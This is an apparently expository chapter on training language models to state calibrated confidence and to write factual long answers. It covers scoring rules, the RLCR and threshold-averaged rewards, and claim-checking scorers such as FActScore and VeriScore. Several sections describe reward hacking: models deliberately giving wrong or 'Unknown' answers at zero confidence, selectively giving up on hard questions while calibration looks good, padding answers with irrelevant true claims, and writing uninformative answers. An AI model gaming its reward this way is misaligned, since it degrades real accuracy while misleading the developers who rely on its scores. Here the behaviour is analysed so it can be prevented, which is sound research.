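Let c be the confidence the model states and p the probability that its answer is right. Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so p here means the share of right answers among cases that the model can't tell apart. If the reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, the model can expect

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

A scoring rule is proper if this is highest at c = p, and strictly proper if it is lower everywhere else.

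One obvious reward, the negative distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, isn't proper. It sets f(c) = −(1 − c) and g(c) = −c. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of −0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.42 if it states 70% confidence, and a higher −0.3 if it states 100%. The expected reward is a straight line in c, so it is highest at one of the ends. Training with this reward would push every confidence above 50% up to 100% and every confidence below 50% down to 0.

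Squaring the distance fixes this. The reward is then the negative of the Brier score for one answer, with f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². The expected reward splits into the same two parts as the Brier score of a group of claims:

$$E(c,p) = -p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on c, and it is highest, at 0, when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of −0.21 if it states 70% confidence and −0.30 if it states 100%.

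The other common choice is the logarithmic score, with f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). The slope of its expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c} = \frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}$$

This is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the maximum is again at c = p.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still about 1, but the log penalty is 9.2, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Developers who train with the log score therefore clip confidence slightly short of 0% and 100%.

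Both rules also reward resolution, so Model B would earn more than Model A under either of them.

### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the clipped log score as the whole reward. Their model first writes an answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts the model only for the stated confidence. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a correct answer.

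The table compares the model before and after training. It never trained on MedQA, which has medical exam questions, or on CommonsenseQA.

| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Before training, the model nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or more, but afterwards it used much more of the scale. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%, as expected because the answers were held fixed. On CommonsenseQA, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but the calibration error did not improve.

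A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right, takes less compute than reward training and was equally well calibrated on TriviaQA. Its ECE was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.82. This supports Schulman's guess that models have an internal signal of what they know. But the probe transferred worse to other datasets, with an ECE of 0.21 on MedQA and 0.48 on CommonsenseQA.

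Other models also improved, though less evenly. After training on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.13 and 0.15 for two Qwen 2.5 models. In a separate run on QAMPARI, where each question has several correct answers, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues note that the method has not been tested on larger ones.

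### Why a proper score alone rewards wrong answers

Training that holds the answers fixed can't improve them. Most developers want one round of training to improve both the answers and the confidence, and a proper scoring rule alone fails badly at that.

The Brier score can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5. If the model instead writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible. A real attempt can match this only if the model is certain to be right. The expected reward also falls from 0 to −0.25 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, so a model can lose reward by becoming more accurate. The log score has the same flaw, with an expected reward of −0.69 at p = 0.5.

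The remedy in Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, is to add 1 for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives a reward of y − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. The first term doesn't depend on c, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right, p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right, and rises with p.

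An honest attempt is the best policy only if the bonus for a correct answer is large enough relative to the Brier term. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 always earns 0, so a model that is 40% sure does better by giving one. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at four levels of p.

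| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Correctness + Brier score | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness + log score | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let S(c, y) be the penalty that a proper rule assigns to confidence c and outcome y, and let λ be the bonus for a right answer. When the model is honest, its expected reward changes with p at the rate

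$$\lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0)$$

The formula has no other terms because a small change in stated confidence has no effect at the optimum. Trying harder never lowers the expected reward if this rate is never negative, so λ must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough unless the confidence is clipped.

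### Results with a correctness bonus

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so that the model would have good reason to be unsure of some answers. The model reasoned about the question, answered, analyzed what might be wrong, and stated its confidence. They trained a second copy with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence only during testing. They also trained a classifier, as large as the model, to predict whether the second copy's answers were right.

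The tests used ordinary HotpotQA questions and six other sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
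| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the untrained model's calibration error, but the remaining error was still large (ECE of 0.21). The model also remained inconsistent on those tasks. When it gave incompatible answers to the same question across repeated attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

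The improvement comes mostly from the reward and partly from the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output was less than half as long. Adding the same kind of analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's advantage over a classifier was smaller on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, both had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward alone. The classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67. Damani and colleagues closed this gap by first fine-tuning the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but that version got only 43.8% right on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning.

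Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 on the six other sets but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, so Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration holds only for the six. Both results fit a model that nearly always states 100% confidence. A model that always does so has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the correctness-trained model's error rates were 46.1% on the six sets and 37% on HotpotQA. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It was therefore behaving almost exactly like Model C, which never hedges, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell because it made fewer errors.

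Wu and colleagues found that ordinary training for correctness on mathematics lowered the calibration error of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 0.33 to 0.22, and raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. So a right-or-wrong reward doesn't always make stated confidence less informative. But it gives the model no reason to get its confidence right, and the result depends on the model and the task.

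### Averaging over thresholds

Wu and colleagues gave up on stating a threshold in the prompt but kept thresholds in the reward. The model states a confidence c, and the training program calculates the reward at every possible threshold t. If c is at least t, the answer stands and earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. If c is below t, the program treats the answer as an abstention, which earns 2t − 1. An answer that has probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is above t.

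The reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer it comes to

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = c + (c - c^2) = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

and for a wrong one to −c + (c − c²) = −c². These are exactly the RLCR rewards, reached from the abstention threshold instead of the Brier score.

The derivation shows how much reward a model loses by misstating its confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but says 80%. It correctly answers at thresholds below 60% and abstains at thresholds above 80%. At each threshold t between the two, it answers when it should abstain and loses 2(t − 0.6) on average. Added up over those thresholds, the loss is 0.2² = 0.04, the same as the (c − p)² in the Brier formula.

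Weighting the thresholds unequally produces other proper rules. Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and near 1, which yields a clipped version of the log score.

They trained the Qwen 3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't require choosing bins. The table compares the evenly weighted reward with ordinary training for correctness.

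| Test set | Reward | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correctness | 70.5% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | Averaged thresholds | 75.5% | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| AIME 2025 | Correctness | 60.8% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| AIME 2025 | Averaged thresholds | 62.1% | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| BeyondAIME | Averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |

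On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did (AUROC 0.90 against 0.71). Wu and colleagues emphasize another measure, the increase in the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model abstains below each confidence threshold. The small model's ratio roughly doubled, while GPT-5's rose by about a quarter. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems to begin with, and averaged over thresholds, it still gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the small model.

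PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that an answer will earn. When the reward is simply correctness, the critic's prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. These estimates were even better calibrated on BeyondAIME, with a smoothed ECE of 0.06. A developer could show readers the critic's estimate instead of the model's stated confidence.

The training carried over much less well to factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested the model on SimpleQA after training it only on mathematics, and it got 5.8% of the questions right. Its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The critic did worse, with a smoothed ECE of 0.67. The model's calibration error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but higher than Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, although the abstract describes it as on par with that of frontier models including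 Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the model was right only about 6% of the time, an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence averaged around 50%. A model that always stated 6% confidence would have had almost no calibration error. The higher AUROC shows that some of what the model learned carried over to trivia, but it still greatly overestimated how much trivia it knew.

### When a reward can be hacked

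Adding 1 for a correct answer works with the Brier score, and averaging over thresholds gives the same reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which other rewards are safe from what they call confidence reward hacking. This happens when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer with low confidence because that earns more reward than an honest attempt.

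The rewards for right and wrong answers can be any pair of smooth functions f(c) and g(c) of the model's confidence c that meet three conditions. Higher confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Honest confidence must maximize the expected reward. The expected reward for an honest attempt must never fall as the model's chance of being right goes up.

If that last requirement fails, a model can earn more reward by being less accurate while staying calibrated. Suppose it could be right 40% of the time, but the reward is higher for stating 20% confidence and being right 20% of the time than for stating 40% and being right 40% of the time. The model can answer properly on half of its attempts, write gibberish on the other half, and state 20% confidence throughout. It would then be right 20% of the time and pass a calibration test, even though its accuracy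 had halved.

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meets all three requirements exactly when

$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c} = -\frac{g'(c)}{c} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and the model states confidence c, earning reward f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Its expected reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). If c = p is the best choice, the slope of this expression must be zero there: p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. At p = 0.8, for example, the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so a small increase in stated confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the reward for a right one.

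The inequality at c = 0 rules out hacking. When the model is honest, its expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. As f never falls and g never rises, the gap is smallest at c = 0. So it is enough to check that a right answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails, because a right answer there earns −1 and a wrong one 0. With a bonus of 1, both earn 0 and the reward passes. If the Brier term counts double, a right answer earns −1 again and the reward fails. (The values at 0 are limits, since the theorem covers confidence strictly between 0 and 1.)

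A plain reward for correctness also passes, but only weakly, because the model gains nothing by either lying or being honest about its confidence. If the slopes in the formula are strictly above zero, honesty is the only best choice. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that meets the three requirements is a weighted average of abstention rewards over different thresholds, of the kind Wu and colleagues used, plus constants that don't favor wrong answers.

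To test whether models exploit the flawed rewards, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. For one version, HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two random paragraphs from each question, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy on that version by difficulty. "Log-1" adds the log score to the point for correctness, "Brier-1" adds the Brier score once, and "Brier-2" adds it twice.

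| Reward | Open to hacking? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-2 | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier-1 | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

When trained with the Brier score or the log score alone, the model stopped giving right answers on all four sets of questions. The two rewards with too small a bonus, Brier-2 and Log-1, had a subtler effect. Under Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones. The formulas predict this, since the incentive to answer wrongly exists only when the chance of being right is low. Giving up earns more reward when that chance is below 50% under Brier-2 and below about 65% under Log-1, so Log-1 should reduce accuracy more, and it did. By the end of training,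 some answers read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

This kind of selective hacking could be hard to notice. If a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones, its overall accuracy may still rise during training, and its calibration may look excellent.

The harm from these rewards varied by dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both Log-1 and Brier-2 drove accuracy to practically zero. On the unmodified HotpotQA, they lowered it by about a point or less. On the hard problems in BigMath, the other mathematics set, accuracy was 31.9% with Brier-2 and 32.3% with the correctness reward, even though a model with so low a chance of success would often earn more reward under Brier-2 by giving up. The theorem identifies which rewards contain an incentive to answer wrongly, but Tan and colleagues leave to future work whether a model will learn to act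 on that incentive during training.

The log score becomes usable if its weight is reduced to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, because hacking then increases the reward only at confidence levels below 1/203. With this reward, accuracy on the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified was 20.9%, almost the same as with the correctness reward. Clipping the confidence at 1/203 would remove the remaining incentive to hack.

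### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

Many rewards satisfy the theorem, and they differ in how they penalize a model for stating the wrong confidence. Brier-1 penalizes overstating and understating by the same amount equally. If the true probability is 50%, stating either 70% or 30% lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

Tan and colleagues arrange a range of safe rewards around this midpoint. At one end is a reward they call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives f(c) = c for a right answer and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. When the true probability is 50%, stating 70% confidence lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 30% lowers it by only 0.032. Towards the other end, Overconfidence-4 reverses the balance, with reductions of about 0.022 for stating 70% and 0.032 for stating 30%. The plain correctness reward is the limit that such rewards approach at the far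 overconfident end.

Honesty is still the best choice under all of these rewards except plain correctness, where it earns no more than any other choice. The asymmetry matters for a model that can't precisely estimate its chances of being right, because it determines whether the model should err towards confidence or doubt. A developer of a medical assistant might prefer a model that errs towards doubt.

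Besides Qwen 2.5 3B, Tan and colleagues tested Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of the question sets. The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. Those trained with the correctness reward were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the rewards moved towards the other end of the range. On BigMath, Brier-1 and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many answers were in an invalid format and counted as wrong.

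A reward that can't be hacked may still weaken training. On DeepMath-103K, the hybrid left Qwen 2.5 3B with 33.1% accuracy on easy problems, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward and 51.1% for Brier-1. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of their safe rewards as largely similar to the correctness reward, which is fair for the other three sets but not for this one. A possible reason is the slope, f(p) − g(p). At p = 0.4, each extra point of accuracy adds 1 point of expected reward under the correctness reward, 0.8 under Brier-1 and only about 0.5 under the hybrid, whose slope shrinks towards zero as p falls. The model still gains by improving, but it gains less on the problems it is least likely to solve, though nobody has tested whether this explains the drop.

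The proofs assume that the grader is always right. Tan and colleagues point out that grading errors can affect the stated confidence, since a model trained this way learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. The proofs also assume that every answer is entirely right or wrong, which leaves out partial credit and questions with several possible answers of different probability.

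Another open problem is how to reward answers to questions that the available information can't settle, such as the HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs missing. A model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess, state a confidence near 0 and explain what is missing. A reward encourages the first response if the answer key counts "not enough information" as correct, and the second if it doesn't. Tan and colleagues don't say whether the key should count it as correct.

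## How a factuality reward model scores a long answer

As Schulman pointed out, a single grade of right or wrong describes a long answer poorly. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. So most factuality reward models split the answer into claims, check each one, and combine the results into one number.

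### One biography, step by step

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a four-sentence biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The biography describes him as a renowned flutist, born in Paris in 1951, who has performed at the Sydney Opera House, made bestselling albums with the violinist Lang Lang, and started his musical career at ten.

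A language model first extracts the claims. Each one has to make sense on its own, so "he" becomes "Yo-Yo Ma". The extractor leaves out anything that no source could settle, such as whether Ma's career is "illustrious". The pipeline then searches for evidence on each claim, and another model, the verifier, compares the claim with what the search found. With good search results, the verdicts should look like this:

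| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 | He was born in 1955 | Unsupported |
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris | He was born in Paris | Supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist | He is a cellist | Unsupported |
| Yo-Yo Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | He has given concerts there | Supported |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | He is a pianist | Unsupported |
| Yo-Yo Ma made many bestselling albums with Lang Lang | No mention of such albums | Unsupported |
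| Yo-Yo Ma's career began when he was ten | He was performing by the age of five | Unsupported |

The simplest reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 2/7, or 0.29. The reward depends on how the extractor divides the text. If it keeps "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1951" as one claim, the wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported, and the reward falls to 1/6, or 0.17. Splitting the text very finely can inflate the reward with trivial truths, such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place", which SAFE, an earlier checker, extracted as claims.

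### FActScore and VeriScore

Most of these pipelines build on two measures that researchers designed for evaluating models. FActScore is the share of supported claims:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here A_y is the list of claims in answer y, and C is a source of knowledge. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia. A model's score is the average of f(y) over the answers in which it didn't abstain. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start. An automated version estimates a model's score with less than 2% error.

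The formula gives every claim the same weight, so calling Ma a flutist lowers the score as much as getting a concert venue wrong. It also measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is true) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there), so a biography whose only claim is true scores 100%.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, wanted a measure that also works for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or invented examples. Their extractor keeps only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The pipeline looks for evidence with Google Search instead of relying on Wikipedia, and the score includes a term for recall. If an answer makes T claims, of which F are supported, then

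$$P = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad R = \min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

K is the number of supported claims that counts as complete. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in answers of the same kind. When the number of supported claims, F, is at most K, the score simplifies to 2F/(T + K), where T is the total number of claims. With K = 10, an answer whose only claim is supported scores 2/11, or about 0.18, instead of the 1 it would get from F/T alone.

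The verifier can find that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. VeriScore counts the last two outcomes as unsupported. This matters because inconclusive claims are common. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they marked 55% as supported, 42% as inconclusive and only 2.8% as contradicted. Some claims were inconclusive because they were too vague, such as one that a certain journal had published a review of a certain topic in 2019, without identifying the review. So a model that hedges by being less precise can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

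### Three kinds of scorer

Checkers like these are slow because they retrieve evidence for every claim. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, which requires scores for many thousands of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reduced this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel on 32 GPUs.

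A trained reward model avoids the searches. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a trained model of truthfulness with checklists prepared in advance. Without parallel processing, the method scored an answer in 57 seconds, compared with 198 for FActScore and 235 for VeriScore. It read about 1,500 tokens (word pieces) per answer, while VeriScore read 336,000. Preparing the checklists and training the reward models took 20 hours, but developers can reuse them in later runs. But a scorer that doesn't look anything up depends on what it learned beforehand, so it is likely to be weakest on obscure facts, where the policy also makes most of its errors.

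The third option scores a claim by how consistent the language model's own answers are, without an outside source of truth. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question has to be precise, since a model could also answer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" with "basketball". They then sampled 20 answers from a small Llama model and grouped the ones that matched. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group.

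A claim gets the same score whether or not it agrees with the largest group. If 14 of the 20 answers give 1955 as Ma's year of birth, then "born in 1955" and "born in 1951" both score 0.7. The method therefore favors biographies that cover subjects on which the model's answers are consistent, but doesn't directly favor true claims about those subjects. It also gives the maximum score to any false claim that the model repeats every time.

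### Training on factuality rankings

Tian and colleagues used a FActScore check against Wikipedia and the consistency score to train two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. For each of 296 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies and compared every pair, marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They did the same with answers to medical questions. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2, tested on people and medical conditions absent from the training data.

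| Training | Biographies: true | False | Share true | Medical: true | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

The Wikipedia check reduced false claims and increased true ones. The consistency score reduced false claims in biographies nearly as much, but it also slightly reduced true ones. It was less dependable with the older Llama 1, where it cut true claims in biographies from 13.8 to 10.6 and increased false claims in medical answers from 6.3 to 6.9.

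FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test, so the model might have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Human checkers also found an improvement, however. They rated Llama 1's biographies 58% accurate before training with the Wikipedia check and 85% after, compared with FActScore's 67% and 92%. GPT-4 rated Llama 1's answers as less conversational after training in 77.5% of cases.

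### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers once. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers and receiving new scores, so it has far more chances to exploit flaws in the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues expected two kinds of exploitation when they built a reward from VeriScore. A model can raise its precision by saying very little, because one true claim is much easier to write than fifty. If the reward also increases with the number of true claims, the model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

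Their reward has a term for each problem:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional true claim adds less than the one before. The third is 1 if the untrained model, acting as judge, prefers the answer to its own, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep the answers relevant and helpful. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

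They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate answers, then trained it with GRPO, using different weights for the reward terms. The table averages the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answer was better than the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
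| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the reward included detail but not relevance, the answers were the worst even though their precision was the highest. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but of little use. Adding the relevance term solved this, unless the weight on detail was too high.

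Training did not lead to very short answers, since even the precision-only reward increased the number of supported claims. One reason may be the 1 in the denominator. A single true claim scores only 1/2, while thirty true claims out of thirty score 0.97, so the precision term also rewards detail. The main model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report uses λ = 0, which means it has no separate detail term. They didn't have humans check these results because of the cost, but they did use different models for training and evaluation.

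### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, see partial credit as the weakness that models exploit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward has only two values:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is binary so that padding an answer can't raise its score. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements to an answer with one error raises its precision, but the binary reward stays at 0. Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, the system picks the eight passages most relevant to the answer, and Qwen 3 32B compares the whole answer with them in one pass, without splitting it into claims. This makes scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

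VeriScore counts a claim as bad unless the evidence supports it, while the binary reward accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked, VeriScore's rule would accept 55% and the binary reward's rule about 97%. The binary reward would also accept an invented detail that no web page mentions. This is one of several ways a checker's mistakes can affect what the model learns.

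Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares answers to general requests.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

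In biographies, the binary reward led the model to drop mostly false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The large fall on AlpacaEval under the VeriScore reward probably doesn't reflect the three-term design, because that reward seems to have been only the share of supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar loss of quality when they left out the relevance term. Answer quality still fell when Chen, Asai and colleagues made VeriScore binary with a cutoff at 0.5, so a binary reward alone isn't enough to prevent the loss. They attribute their method's success to combining a binary reward with a verdict on the whole answer.

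On short questions, the reward gives "I don't know" a 1, the same as a correct answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for answering and 1 for abstaining, so the reward alone would favor always abstaining. The KL penalty keeps the model from doing so. Switching to "I don't know" gains 1 − p, which is 0.05 for an answer that is 95% likely to be right and 0.8 for one that is 20% likely. With a suitable penalty, only the larger gain is enough to justify the change in behavior. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

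Saying nothing is also the safest way to earn a reward of 1 on long answers. With the KL coefficient β at 0.001, one model learned to write short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen 3 8B used 0.001, so the safe value apparently depends on the model. β is therefore part of the reward design, because it determines how much uncertain content the model keeps.

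A later comparison found smaller benefits from both rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with each reward and measured VeriScore's F1 on five sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Qwen 3 4B got slightly worse with both, falling from 60.6 to just under 60, and Qwen 3 8B changed by less than half a point. Differences in training setup may explain the smaller benefits, since Luo and colleagues ran the two rewards as baselines for their own method. The different measure doesn't explain them, because a model that makes the same number of true claims and half as many claims overall should have a higher F1.

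### What the scorer does with a hedge

Suppose the biography had read "Yo-Yo Ma was probably born in 1951". A scorer could ignore "probably", discard the claim as uncheckable, or score the hedge by checking whether "probably" expresses the right amount of confidence in the claim. None of the pipelines above scores the hedge.

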